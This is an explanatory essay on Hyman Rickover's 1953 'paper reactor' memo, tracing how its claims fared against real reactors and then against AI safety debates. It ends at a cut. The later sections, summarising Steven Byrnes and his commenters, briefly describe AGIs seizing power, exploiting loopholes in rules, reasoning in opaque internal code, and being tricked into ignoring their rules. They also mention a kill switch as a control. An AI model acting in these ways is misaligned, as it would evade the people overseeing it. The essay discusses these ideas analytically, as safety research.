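# Rickover's "paper reactor" memo and its use in judging AI designs

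## What Rickover wrote in 1953, and why

The "paper reactor" memo is a one-page text on how to judge proposals for nuclear reactors. Hyman Rickover, the American naval officer in charge of building the first nuclear submarine's reactor, wrote it in June 1953. He divided reactors into "academic" ones, which existed only as studies, and "practical" ones, which somebody was building, and remarked that academic reactors almost always looked simpler, cheaper and quicker to finish. "Paper reactor" is a later popular name for what Rickover called an academic reactor. Nuclear engineers still quote him when a new type of reactor attracts publicity, and some writers now apply his argument to artificial intelligence.

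### What a power reactor does

A power reactor splits uranium atoms in its fuel to make heat, which raises steam to drive a turbine. The split atoms leave behind lighter atoms, called fission products. Many of these are intensely radioactive, so engineers seal the fuel in a metal skin called cladding. A coolant flows past the cladding and carries the heat away. The options for the submarine were water, helium and liquid metal. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) lists their drawbacks in its history of the site: water boils in the core unless it is under pressure, helium was hard to get and contain, and liquid metal conducted heat well but would take longer to make safe.

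Burn-up is the energy that operators get from a given mass of fuel before they remove it, measured in megawatt-days per ton. A ton of fuel that gives ten megawatts of heat for a thousand days has a burn-up of 10,000. Splitting one gram of uranium yields roughly one megawatt-day, so a burn-up of 10,000 means that about one atom in every hundred has split. Fuel is expensive to make and handle, so power costs more when the fuel wears out early.

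### Rickover in June 1953

Rickover signed the text as a captain, though most people who quote it call him Admiral Rickover. He had held that rank since 1942, and two Navy selection boards had passed him over for rear admiral, according to *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), a history sponsored by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency then in charge of American reactor work. Under the Navy's rules he would have to retire on 30 June 1953. His staff took the matter to Congress, a Senate committee held up thirty-nine other promotions, and the Navy gave way. A board that met in March kept him on for a year. He was still waiting for promotion on 5 June, the date on the text, and another board picked him for rear admiral in July.

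Rickover's reactor had only just begun to run when he wrote the memo. The reactor, called Mark I, was a land-based prototype built inside a section of submarine hull near Arco, Idaho. Late on 30 March 1953 it went critical, meaning that it sustained a chain reaction for the first time, at less than a hundredth of a horsepower. On 31 May it sent steam to a turbine and produced several thousand kilowatts. *Submarine Reactor* (1953), a notice in Physics Today that month, reported that the plant was in initial operation and that full power was expected shortly. Rickover wrote the memo five days after the reactor first drove the turbine, and about three weeks before a 100-hour test run that, plotted on a chart in the control room, covered the distance to Ireland.

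Hewlett and Duncan call Mark I the first fully engineered reactor able to produce practical amounts of energy reliably, so hardly anyone but Rickover could speak in 1953 as the builder of a practical reactor. According to INL, developers normally tested the principle first, then built a prototype of less than full size, then a demonstration plant, and then the final plant. Rickover was in a hurry and ordered a full-scale prototype at once. His engineers therefore ran into the awkward details early, though such haste may seem odd in a man now remembered for his warnings against glib plans.

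### The text, step by step

Rickover (1953), in *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo*, to use the title under which the text now circulates online, begins with the people who have to make decisions about atomic power without knowing reactors closely. They want to know a plant's purpose, its price, its construction time, and how reliably and for how many years it will run. On almost every point they get conflicting answers. Rickover puts the confusion down to a failure to separate the academic from the practical, and he gives eight marks of each. Here they are in paraphrase, rearranged so that opposites face each other:

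| Academic reactor | Practical reactor |
|---|---|
| Simple | Complicated |
| Small | Large |
| Light | Heavy |
| Cheap | Very expensive |
| Quick to build | Slow to build, because of engineering problems |
| Needs little development; mostly off-the-shelf parts | Needs immense development, on items that seem trivial |
| Under study, with no construction going on | Under construction now |
| Suits many purposes | (no counterpart) |
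| (no counterpart) | Behind schedule |

Seven of the eight traits Rickover lists for the academic reactor have opposites in his list for the practical one. The two unmatched traits are that the academic reactor is flexible in purpose and that the practical one is behind schedule. A study has no schedule to miss, and nobody has yet had to choose which of its many purposes to give up. Rickover begins the practical list with the fact that the reactor is being built. He ends the academic list with the fact that its reactor is not, so readers learn why it has seven attractive features only after reading them all.

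He then compares the designers. The academic designer works with paper and "a pencil with an eraser", so he can rub out a mistake, while the practical designer wears his around his neck, where everyone can see it. Rickover calls the academic designer a dilettante with no real responsibility for his projects, free to enjoy elegant ideas and dismiss their shortcomings as "mere technical details". The practical designer has to solve those details, which takes people, time and money.

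Rickover then explains why decision-makers hear so much more from the academic side. Academic designers have more time and inclination to write reports and give talks. They also don't know what is wrong with their plans, so they present them fluently and confidently. The people building reactors, humbled by the experience, "speak less and worry more". Rickover doubts that authors will ever label their own ideas as academic or practical, so he asks only that authors and audience keep the distinction in mind.

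### The fuel example

Between the two lists and the passage about the pencil, Rickover works through an example, the only place where he gives numbers. He imagines a fairly conventional academic power reactor. Its fuel rods are natural or slightly enriched uranium (enriched uranium has more than the natural share of the form that splits readily). The rods reach a burn-up of at least 10,000 megawatt-days per ton. A simple cladding keeps the fission products in, and the assembly sits in high-pressure water at 600 °F (about 315 °C).

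He compares this with the best result engineers had achieved with a fuel element of this type, which was 4,000 megawatt-days per ton. The designer's minimum was two and a half times that. At 4,000, an operator would need two and a half tons of fuel to produce the energy projected in the study for one ton, and the cost of making and handling fuel would rise to match.

The assumption about cladding was even less realistic. Hanford, the government's plutonium works in Washington State, and its related laboratories had spent eight years without finding a cladding technique that performed really satisfactorily in water at 200 °F (93 °C). The academic design assumed a cladding that worked at 600 °F. Water at 200 °F is a little below its normal boiling point, but at 600 °F it stays liquid only under about a hundred times atmospheric pressure and, as Rickover points out, reacts violently with uranium.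 A pinhole in the cladding would let fission products out and let hot water in to react with the fuel. The assumptions also depend on one another, since fuel that stays in the reactor long enough to reach a high burn-up needs cladding that lasts just as long.

Rickover refers to Chalk River, the Ontario laboratory where an accident in December 1952 had damaged fuel in the NRX research reactor, to show what happens when cladding fails. Once some fission products have escaped, he says, the plant becomes very difficult to maintain. The drawing covers all of this in one phrase, "a simple cladding technique".

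### Where the text appeared

The source of the text puzzled people for years. Many copies cite a "Journal of Reactor Science and Engineering" for June 1953. *Paper quotations, real quotations* (2006), a post on the American nuclear industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes, reports that the blogger searched the catalogues of several research libraries, including the Library of Congress, and found no journal of that name. Someone had told the blogger that the words came from Rickover's testimony to a congressional committee about cost overruns.

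N. Touran, who put Rickover's text online in 2022, gives the source as volume 3, number 3, of the classified *Journal of Reactor Science and Technology*. The Technical Information Service's *Nuclear Science and Technology* (1955) names that journal as a predecessor and lists four issues of volume 3 between March and December 1953. If the issues were evenly spaced, the third came out around September, which would make June the date Rickover wrote the piece, not the date of publication. Touran adds that the text was later reproduced in congressional testimony, among other places, which would account for what the blogger had heard.

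Rickover's text was an editorial in a technical journal. Power Magazine's *Hyman Rickover on Nuclear Designs* calls it a memo, as most people do, and QED Fusion's *A Word to the Wise* (2025) calls it a famous speech. Some copies are written as a letter ending "Yours faithfully" and keep the jokes but omit the fuel example and its numbers.

Rickover worries about officials and "the interested public", but the public could not read the journal because it was classified. His first readers had security clearances and a professional interest in reactors, and many of them had presumably written the studies he was mocking.

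### The quarrel over a civilian reactor

Rickover was also in a dispute over one of his projects at the time. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the new Eisenhower administration cancelled his project to build a reactor for an aircraft carrier in the spring of 1953 to save money. The military chiefs had wanted its land-based prototype to make plutonium for weapons and generate electricity as well. Rickover had warned in 1951 that these aims conflicted, because a ship's reactor should run as long as possible between refuellings, but long runs delay the recovery of plutonium and leave it of limited use for bombs. The "omnibus reactor" on his academic list sounds much like this proposal.

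On 30 April he tried to save the carrier reactor at a meeting with Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, and Robert LeBaron, who chaired the committee linking the armed services to the AEC. They told him it should be possible to adapt the submarine reactor instead. LeBaron added that private industry was ready to develop and pay for large power reactors, which did not match what Rickover knew of his own contractors. Rickover failed to convince Kyes.

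The AEC then proposed to turn the cancelled project into a civilian power station, and officials argued over who should build it. Lawrence Hafstad, the AEC's director of reactor development, and Stuart McLain, one of his branch chiefs, wanted to spend some months comparing designs, with the national laboratories and industry taking part. Rickover proposed to build the carrier design without its shipboard features. On 16 June the commissioners met without their staff and gave him the job.

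The editorial is dated eleven days before that meeting. The dates and the subject suggest that the quarrel prompted it, though this is an inference. The AEC was choosing between more studies and a team already building reactors, so Rickover was an interested party. Hafstad's side also had a good argument. He expected Rickover to deliver a working reactor, but feared that it might not show nuclear power at its most efficient or economical. A rule of trusting whoever is already building will favour the design that was started first, whether or not it is the best one.

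### What he claimed

The editorial contains three separate claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

One of Rickover's points is that unbuilt designs look better than they are. Engineers discover most of the costs during construction, so comparing a study with a project being built means comparing hoped-for costs with actual ones. Rickover's own record supports this. In 1950 his group collected feasibility studies for the carrier reactor within two weeks, and his draft proposal had the land prototype finished in 1953. Early in 1952 he estimated that the job would take four years and up to $150 million. By the time the project was cancelled, the completion date in the first proposal had arrived and there was no reactor. Slow decisions in Washington caused much of that delay, but the estimate had also grown from roughly three years to four.

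Rickover also claims that the hidden trouble lies in items that seem trivial, and he singles out corrosion. This claim is narrower and easier to check. The 100-hour run at the end of June gave it a small confirmation. At about the sixtieth hour the motor generators began to malfunction, the instruments became erratic and a large coolant pump started making strange noises. Hewlett and Duncan note that nothing went wrong with the nuclear components, which the engineers had worked on so anxiously. That attention seems to have made the difference, which suggests a slightly different lesson from Rickover's, that the parts that fail are the ones nobody thought worth worrying about.

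The last claim, that those who know least speak most confidently, has the weakest support. Rickover offers no evidence for it beyond his own observation, and he was himself a practical man who did not stay silent. Earlier that year, his staff had helped a congressman prepare praise of him for the *Congressional Record* and had briefed a senator on his case.

Rickover does not claim that academic designs must fail. Every practical reactor, including the Mark I, was once a study, and the editorial gives no test for identifying which studies will succeed. That same month, he was about to build a close relative of a reactor he had just presented as academic. The imaginary reactor in his fuel example used natural or slightly enriched uranium in high-pressure water. The directive that his group drafted, and that the commissioners approved on 16 June, called for slightly enriched uranium and pressurized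 water. Water-cooled reactors eventually went far beyond 10,000 megawatt-days per ton.

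## How the memo's claims fared with real reactors

Two of Rickover's own projects soon tested the claims in his editorial. One was the line of water-cooled reactors that led from the submarine Nautilus to the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The other was the sodium-cooled reactor of the submarine Seawolf. A molten-salt reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, raises the question of who decides whether a reactor is practical. A more recent case is the plant that the American company NuScale planned for customers in Utah but never built.

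### Water: the Nautilus and Shippingport

The nuclear submarine began as a paper reactor. In late 1945, Philip Abelson of the Naval Research Laboratory drew a nuclear plant, cooled by a sodium-potassium alloy, into the plans of a submarine. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1970), the laboratory predicted that a concerted effort could put such a boat into operation in about two years. It would travel at 26 to 30 knots underwater and run for many years without refuelling.

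The Nautilus put to sea in January 1955, nine years later, with a water-cooled reactor. The Navy had not made a concerted effort from the start, which partly excuses the delay. The promise of endurance proved more accurate. Hewlett and Duncan report that the first core, or load of reactor fuel, cost $4 million and drove the ship 62,000 miles, while the third cost about $3 million and lasted 140,000 miles.

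Rickover had to make the estimates himself for Shippingport, the civilian station that the AEC gave him in June 1953. In July he estimated that construction would cost no more than $55 million, from the purchase of the site to the first load of fuel, and would finish in the autumn of 1957. Hafstad had guessed $75 million. By January 1957 the nuclear part alone looked likely to cost $55 million, up from an authorised $37.7 million. Rickover's completion date proved much more accurate than his cost estimate, though only because he drove the contractors hard all summer. The reactor started up on 2 December 1957 and reached its full 60 megawatts of electricity three weeks later.

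Most of the extra cost came from ordinary construction work. The estimate for installing equipment rose from $3.2 million in 1954 to $12.8 million in 1957, while the estimate for the core, the most novel part, rose much less. Eight weeks before testing was due to begin, welders had finished fewer than a quarter of the pipe welds. Westinghouse, which was building the reactor, later found hundreds of faulty valves and instruments already installed and rushed them back to the manufacturers. These problems fit Rickover's warning about apparently trivial items well. Rickover put the plant's operating costs at about ten times those of an ordinary steam station, though Westinghouse had never expected such a small first plant to compete on price.

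Fuel is the best test of the editorial because Rickover gave figures for it. He contrasted an assumed burn-up of 10,000 megawatt-days per ton with a best result of 4,000. His own group asked for at least 3,000 megawatt-days, presumably per ton, for Shippingport, and even that was hard to achieve. Uranium metal swells as its atoms split, and it reacts with hot water. In 1953 Rickover told Bettis, the Westinghouse laboratory near Pittsburgh, to look for a uranium alloy that would resist corrosion. Its engineers exposed alloys containing molybdenum, niobium or silicon to hot water and radiation, and concluded that corrosion failures were likely to be severe.

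The alternative was uranium dioxide, a ceramic that Bettis had studied much less. Rickover distrusted it because he feared that equal study would turn up just as many drawbacks, an argument that could have come from his editorial. On 26 April 1955 he heard both sides at Bettis, telephoned a British metallurgist to check one point, and chose the oxide against his own earlier view. Had he stuck to his suspicion of the less familiar option, he would have picked the worse fuel. The first core ran for the equivalent of 5,800 hours at full power, against a specification of 3,000, and most later power reactors used the same material.

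Oxide fuel in zirconium cladding made the later gains in burn-up possible. Uranium dioxide does not react violently with water, and it keeps its shape much better than uranium metal as fission products build up inside it. Zirconium alloys resist corrosion in hot water and absorb few of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Manufacturers later improved these alloys, notably by adding niobium, so the cladding could stay in the reactor longer. They also raised the enrichment, the share of uranium atoms that split readily, from the natural level of about 0.7% to as much as about 5% in modern fuel. The best fuel now exceeds 60,000 megawatt-days per ton, six times the burn-up Rickover had thought fanciful, in water at roughly the 600 °F of his example.

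The academic designer in the example was therefore right that water-cooled fuel could do what he claimed, and it could do far more, but he underestimated the effort required. The "simple" cladding was indeed a plain metal tube, but Rickover's organisation had to set up its own zirconium production to get the metal.

### Sodium: the Seawolf

Sodium looked better than water in several ways. It conducts heat very well and stays liquid without high pressure. According to Defense Media Network, the Seawolf's reactor was more compact than that of the Nautilus and used superheated steam, which is heated beyond its boiling point so that a turbine can draw more work from it. Rickover's team nevertheless preferred water and kept sodium as its back-up because, according to Atomic Insights' *Pressurized Water*, engineers already had long experience with high-pressure vessels from steam and chemical plants.

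Sodium reacts violently with water, and in a steam generator only the tube walls separate them. Engineers at Knolls, General Electric's laboratory in New York State, therefore designed double-walled tubes with mercury between the walls, so that mercury in the sodium would reveal a leak. They had the land prototype ready in the spring of 1955, two years after Rickover's Mark I, and in June it ran at full power for the equivalent of more than two thousand miles. In July they found mercury in the sodium, and by the end of the summer every superheater had also leaked.

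The reactor had the same trouble in the submarine. During a full-power run in August 1956, leaking coolant alloy, which had replaced the mercury, helped crack two steam pipes, and a superheater leaked. The engineers bypassed the superheater, losing power and some of the superheated steam that had made sodium attractive. By the time the Seawolf completed its first sea trials in February 1957, Rickover had told the AEC that he would replace the reactor. He called sodium plants "expensive to build, complex to operate" and prone to long shutdowns after minor faults. The submarine entered the shipyard in 1958 to receive a water reactor like the one in the Nautilus.

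Water plants leaked as well. According to INL, a condenser tube and then a steam generator developed leaks during Mark I's simulated Atlantic crossing in 1953, but the crew kept the run going. A small leak of water into water is a nuisance, but one between sodium and water can be disastrous. The engineers at Knolls knew this from the beginning and used mercury for that reason, but they could not learn from drawings how often the metal would crack.

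The Seawolf supports Rickover's claim about corrosion and small parts better than any other case here, but it gives less support to his two lists. In 1953 the sodium reactor was a real project with contractors and delays, so anyone sorting reactors by his criteria would have classed it as practical, alongside Mark I. Its failure also didn't prove that sodium could not work. Hewlett and Duncan point out that the Navy would have had to solve the leaks if the Nautilus plant had failed, but the success of the Nautilus made that effort unnecessary.

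### Molten salt, and who decides what is practical

In a molten-salt reactor, the uranium is part of a hot liquid salt that flows through the reactor and carries the heat away. There are no fuel rods, so there is no cladding to fail, and operators can add fuel or remove fission products without shutting down. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a small reactor of this type in 1954, as part of a plan for a nuclear-powered bomber, and a larger one, the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment, from 1965 to 1969. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the laboratory, hoped to build a breeder next, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses.

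Milton Shaw joined Rickover's group in 1950, studied under Weinberg at Oak Ridge, and took charge of the main cooling system at Shippingport. From 1964 to 1973 he ran reactor development at the AEC, where he put the breeder money into sodium-cooled reactors on the grounds that they were more mature. The molten-salt programme lost its funding, and Weinberg left Oak Ridge in 1973. Supporters of molten-salt reactors still blame Shaw for both.

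Weinberg thought that the field had narrowed too soon. He once calculated that the possible fuels, coolants and moderators (materials that slow neutrons down) could make about a thousand distinct reactors. In his view, the pressurized-water reactor succeeded more because the Navy chose to put it in a submarine than because it was better. After that, other types became too expensive to pursue. Weinberg had little reason to resent the pressurized-water reactor's success, since he had proposed the design himself.

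His complaint points to the most serious objection to Rickover's distinction. A design stays academic until someone pays to build it, and the people with the money, who often have a design of their own, can refuse to pay because it is academic. When the AEC chose Rickover's plan in 1953, the heads of the national laboratories objected to spending nearly all the available money on one reactor that offered no impressive advance. The foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) describes how Rickover personally controlled huge sums in contracts, and with them the fortunes of companies.

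In 1955 General Electric proposed to study lighter reactors for surface ships with two partners and without Rickover's supervision. He objected that the work had to start from a sound engineering principle that made a lighter, cheaper plant possible, not from the wish for one. The Navy paid for the study anyway. In 1957 the companies recommended a gas-cooled reactor, a type that Rickover's group had already rejected, and he killed the idea late in 1958. Hewlett and Duncan think that his technical judgment was probably correct, but also that it was reasonable for senior admirals to ask whether one group should decide on its own which ideas were feasible.

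Shaw also had reasons to doubt the molten-salt breeder. The Oak Ridge experiment produced only about eight megawatts of heat, had no turbine and bred no fuel, so the breeder that Weinberg wanted was still a study even though a molten-salt reactor had run for four years. In 1972 Shaw's division published an evaluation that listed the unsolved problems, including cracks in the metal that held the salt, radioactive tritium that could escape through hot pipes, and the plant needed to clean the fuel. Rickover had accused academic designers of dismissing just this kind of detail. But the sodium programme that Shaw chose did no better. It led to the Clinch River breeder in Tennessee, which Congress stopped funding in 1983 before it was finished.

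The best defence of Shaw comes from Touran (2025), in *Rickover's Memo as a Dunning-Kruger Curve*. Touran points out that the molten-salt reactor did get its demonstration, and that the result did not convince its funders. He adds that a reactor's developers and their allies always believe the programme should have continued, so their protests are weak evidence that it should have. Other countries, where Shaw had no say, also did not pursue molten-salt reactors for decades until China built a test reactor, which counts against the idea that ending the programme was a simple injustice.

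That reply answers Shaw better than it answers the objection, because even an insider's successful demonstration may not lead others to adopt the design. Shippingport's core had a small "seed" of highly enriched uranium inside a "blanket" of natural uranium, so operators could refuel it by replacing only the seed. The design exceeded all expectations, but the industry hardly used it again, presumably because it was expensive to design and develop.

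### NuScale's Utah project

NuScale's design is far more conventional than Oak Ridge's. Each module is a small pressurized-water reactor with a built-in steam generator, and a power station consists of several modules side by side. In 2015 a group of municipal utilities in Utah and nearby states announced that it would build the first station at INL. According to Nuclear News' *DOE-NE's handling of failed CFPP* (2026), the plan began as twelve 50-megawatt modules, or 600 megawatts in all, then grew to 720 megawatts, and in 2021 shrank to six larger modules totaling 462 megawatts. The planned start of operation slipped from the mid-2020s in early announcements to 2029 by the project's end.

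The target price for power from the twelve-module plant was $55 per megawatt-hour. It rose to $58 when the utilities halved the number of modules, according to the energy analyst Schlissel, and reached $89 in January 2023. The estimated construction cost had meanwhile risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, according to figures that NRECA (2023), the association of American rural electric cooperatives, took from a research institute critical of the project. A later federal audit put the total at $8.03 billion. The $89 price already reflected federal subsidies. Schlissel puts the newer ones at about $30 per megawatt-hour, so the real cost of the power was closer to $120.

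NuScale blamed inflation. World Nuclear News' *Further cost refinements announced for first US SMR plant* quotes the company as saying that prices for steel piping and plate had risen by more than half since 2020. That must explain a good deal of the roughly 75 percent rise in the construction estimate, but steel is only part of the cost of a power station. In November 2023 the partners ended the project because they did not expect to find enough buyers for the electricity.

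The case supports Rickover's point that unbuilt plants look cheap. He thought engineers discover the real costs by building, but here most of the increase appeared in a more detailed estimate before construction began, and the utilities could withdraw having lost comparatively little. His two lists leave out the considerable useful work done between a study and construction.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved NuScale's 77-megawatt module in May 2025, and in February 2026 the shareholders of Romania's nuclear operator voted to go ahead with six modules at a former coal plant in Doicești. In August, NuScale Power (2026) reported that it was still working to meet the conditions attached to that vote. Its partner ENTRA1 was still negotiating a contract to sell power to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility. World Nuclear News' *ENTRA1 teams up with Sargent & Lundy for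 SMR deployment* (2026) describes that plan, which covers up to six gigawatts. In October NuScale hired a South Korean manufacturer to make the upper section of the reactor vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Doosan to manufacture upper reactor vessel for NuScale SMR* (2026). Manufacturing of parts is starting, but no NuScale plant is running eleven years after the Utah announcement.

A competitor to NuScale's design looks worse because it is further along. Ontario Power Generation is building the first of four small water-cooled BWRX-300 reactors at Darlington in Canada. In November 2026 it admitted that the unit would miss its target date of October 2030 and exceed its budget of 7.7 billion Canadian dollars. *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR is Behind Schedule* (Keefer, 2026) quotes the utility blaming the reactor supplier's unfinished engineering. Anyone comparing the two designs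 that month would have found bad news from Darlington and little from NuScale, which had no construction site where such problems could arise.

### How nuclear engineers use the text now

Engineers and trade journalists mostly quote Rickover to temper enthusiasm for new designs. Power Magazine published his text in response to "recent hype" about molten salt, thorium, a fusion reactor and half a dozen other alternatives to the water-cooled reactor. The text is a fair caution about prices and dates, but it gives no reason to prefer one of those designs to another. The magazine's list also includes both types that engineers had already built and run and types that existed only as proposals.

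In June 2025, Touran redrew the popular Dunning-Kruger curve for people who develop reactors and listed how far various programmes had got along it. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overrate their grasp of it. In the popular curve, confidence rises sharply with a little experience, collapses with a little more, and then slowly recovers. Touran's version illustrates Rickover's remark about confident academics and humbled builders, but it is not based on measurements, so it does not add to the evidence for that remark.

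Sodium-cooled reactors reached commercial demonstration several times in Europe and America and then died out there, but Russia still generates power with them and China is building more. High-temperature gas-cooled reactors performed poorly in Germany and Colorado, and decades later China got one to work. Some British, French and Soviet designs grew into commercial fleets before better-performing reactors, mostly pressurized-water ones, replaced them. Touran suggests that Canada's heavy-water reactors may have had the fewest unpleasant surprises.

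Utilities had to make major and costly changes to water-cooled reactors after a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. At San Onofre in California, the owners put a second containment around the first. Nearly all of these lessons came after Rickover described the practical reactor.

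## How the memo and its argument are used about AI

Few people outside nuclear engineering quote Rickover's memo, and searches found only one published piece that applies it to AI. *Academic vs. Practical Decisions in Process/Reactor Safety* (Paradies, 2026) reprints the memo and recommends it to executives and politicians who supervise dangerous technology without much technical training. Mark Paradies writes for TapRooT, a company that specialises in finding the causes of industrial accidents. His list of seven industries includes oil refining, healthcare and nuclear weapons, and ends with AI. He advises leaders to inspect work in person, learn the technology, test a prototype before full production and avoid hoping for the best. He does not call any AI system or plan academic, or discuss whether Rickover's distinction between academic and practical reactors applies to software.

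The nearest other use of the memo in computing is an older one. In *This One Technology Will Solve All of Your Problems*, Sutton (2019) describes showing it to fellow software engineers who want to adopt a new tool. Unlike a paper reactor, the tool already exists, but the engineers have only planned to use it. Sutton argues that it seems easy to them because they know nothing about it yet. Rickover thought academic designers were innocently unaware of the difficulties, but Sutton also suspects a commercial motive, since companies give software away partly as marketing and a start-up that hopes to sell support has little reason to dwell on the drawbacks.

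Most recent citations still concern nuclear power. The Washington Times (2026) used the distinction in January to urge America to build more nuclear plants, although the memo was a warning about glib plans.

### Rickover as a model of organisation

Writers on AI are more likely to mention Rickover for his management than for his memo. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, looks for lessons in organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. It credits Rickover with a programme that trained teenagers to serve on nuclear aircraft carriers, apparently without an incident. The post, written after about ten hours of reading, concludes that some of the methods might transfer to AI companies, but that they suit work in which mistakes show up quickly, which is less true of AI research. The writer thought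 the design of new carrier aircraft, which mostly seem to work, might be a better guide, but had found nothing on how the designers manage it. How to design new aircraft that work is a question much closer to the subject of Rickover's memo than how to train crews.

Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, two American naval officers, want the Navy to put one person in charge of turning AI into working weapons. In their War on the Rocks article *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, they point out that the Navy formally asked for a nuclear submarine in 1947, when it had no nuclear-trained submariners or nuclear shipyards, and had the Nautilus at sea in under eight years. They also want rigorous training that teaches operators not to trust algorithms blindly. Rickover wrote his editorial against people who thought the concept was most of the work. McLemore and Jimenez say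 useful military AI is already "proven in concept" and the Navy now needs an organisation to build it.

In *Rickover's Lessons*, which is about industrial policy and not AI, Yang describes how Rickover stationed engineers at contractors' sites to report problems directly to him, and took home copies of his staff's drafts every night. Such thorough management helps an organisation find awkward details early, but it cannot make a flawed design sound, as the Seawolf's leaks showed.

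### Achiam's specification and Byrnes's seven steps

The full argument about AI that comes closest to Rickover's does not mention him. It began in 2021, when Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that AI developers would "get there" by adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam counted himself among those who worry that AI could cause a global catastrophe, but thought most of them had made a very stupid mistake by rejecting those practices. In 2022 he urged them to write a specification of what a system must do and within what tolerances. He pictured hundreds of pages listing specific behaviours and acceptable errors for each area of use. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* notes the same preference for concrete work in the safety papers he recommended that November.

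Steven Byrnes replied some years later in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that could do the work of the most capable people. Byrnes is a physicist who now works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He did early design and feasibility studies, so in Rickover's terms he was an academic designer working near practical ones.

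High-reliability engineering is the practice of specifying, modelling and testing a system so thoroughly that it should work the first time it matters. Byrnes describes it roughly as follows:

1. Engineers know exactly what the device must do in every situation they care about. A sensor, for example, must deliver a measurement every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise.
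2. They know what conditions the device will meet, including heat, vibration and deliberate attack.
3. They understand it well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts, allowing for parts that fail. This usually leads them to add backups, safety margins and inspections.
4. They compare the predictions with simulations and laboratory tests. They collect many measurements instead of a simple pass or fail, because an unexpected reading may reveal something the theory left out.
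5. They run realistic full-scale tests and check those measurements against the theory too.
6. They inspect the device at each stage of building, and check both that it matches the specification and that the specification matches the real need.
7. Their organisation investigates faults and near misses, and employs people who take care even when nobody is watching.

Engineers sometimes have to skip part of the fifth step. Byrnes's colleagues could not test their instrument in the solar atmosphere, but it worked there the first time because they understood it and had tested it in other ways.

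The list also shows why a specification alone achieves little. The designer in Rickover's fuel example had a specification but lacked the third step, any knowledge of fuel and cladding that would let him predict that they could meet it.

### Why the steps fail for autonomous AI

Byrnes imagines an owner who wants an AGI to make $250 billion as Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running a company. Nobody gave Bezos a specification in 1994 that led to Amazon's cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist until he and his employees invented it. An AI in his place would work on tasks that nobody can now describe, using methods that nobody has thought of, in a world that might have changed a great deal. It would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check. The first two steps therefore fail at once, because the AI would be valuable largely for doing work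 that its owner could not specify in advance.

Byrnes nevertheless thinks that developers need the whole method. They can test an AGI in a confined setting, but at some point AGIs will act freely in the world and have a chance to take power permanently. As with the solar probe, that first real occasion has to go well, and he knows of no other way to make a system work the first time in a very new situation. He suggests that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions, but says he does not know how to write or test one.

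Here he disagrees with Rickover as well as Achiam. Rickover expected builders to discover the problems by building, as his own team did with Mark I, which works if the builders survive their mistakes and can try again.

Byrnes also responds to the suggestion that developers need only specify what an AI must not do, such as break the law. He argues that an AI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, while for one that obeys the spirit, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. The second claim goes too far, because detailed examples can show what a vague rule means, as courts partly do for laws. But examples would not make the AI want to follow the rule, and Byrnes is right that this is the harder part.

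Others hope that AI will improve gradually enough for developers to correct it by trial and error. Byrnes answers with an analogy. If physicists feared that a bomb of a certain size might set the atmosphere on fire, exploding one a tenth as large and then one a fifth as large would not show whether the full-size bomb was safe. The analogy slightly understates the value of small tests, since their measurements could help to check a theory of how the atmosphere burns. Without such a theory, though, a series of harmless explosions would be little evidence that the next larger bomb was safe.

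### What the commenters answered

Achiam's wish has largely come true for today's chatbots. One commenter on Byrnes's post explained that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT now consists of writing a giant specification, which grows as the models become more capable. It covers what the model should do when someone asks for help making a bioweapon, asks for medical advice or asks whether it is conscious. Another commenter found current models fairly easy to align this way. Byrnes still thinks people who write such documents with AGI in mind are wasting their time, but the approach has been useful on systems people actually run, which counts in Achiam's favour.

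The second commenter doubted that this success would last, because developers may soon ask AI to design more efficient successors. Those successors might reason in an internal code instead of words, which would make them harder to understand and align.

A commenter challenged Byrnes more directly, wanting engineers to first make AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks, for example by making a single response from a model withstand certain kinds of attack 99.99 percent of the time. The commenter argued that car makers do not solve every problem that cars cause in society, but safer cars still help. Byrnes replied that this was like perfecting a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour and then driving it fast in cold rain.

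His point is about distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. He distinguishes reliability, doing a given thing well in familiar conditions, from robustness, continuing to do it well when conditions change. Language models can be reliable without being robust. As evidence he points out that, after years of work by developers, users can still trick every model into ignoring its rules. The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, since Byrnes doesn't object to narrow tests, only to treating them as evidence about autonomous AI.

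Several commenters looked for ways to avoid having to predict an AI's every action. One pointed out that a data centre would run many AIs, so engineers could build a dependable system from undependable parts. Suppose three systems decide by majority vote, and each is independently wrong once in a thousand decisions. At least two will be wrong only about three times in a million. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake in the same situation, and then voting helps little.

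Another recommended the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which designers specify the outcomes they must prevent and the conditions that make those outcomes possible. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, its designers ensure that it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm. Byrnes expects a capable AI, unlike lightning, to search for conditions that the designers forgot. A third commenter proposed a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts the power to the data centre. Engineers could make such a switch very reliable, but its operators would still have to recognise in time that they should use it.

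A commenter who had worked on large cloud systems said that beyond about 99.9 percent reliability, each further improvement takes far more money than the last and forces engineers to leave out far more features. The commenter expected competitors to overtake any company that accepted those tradeoffs.

### Against theorists and against laboratories

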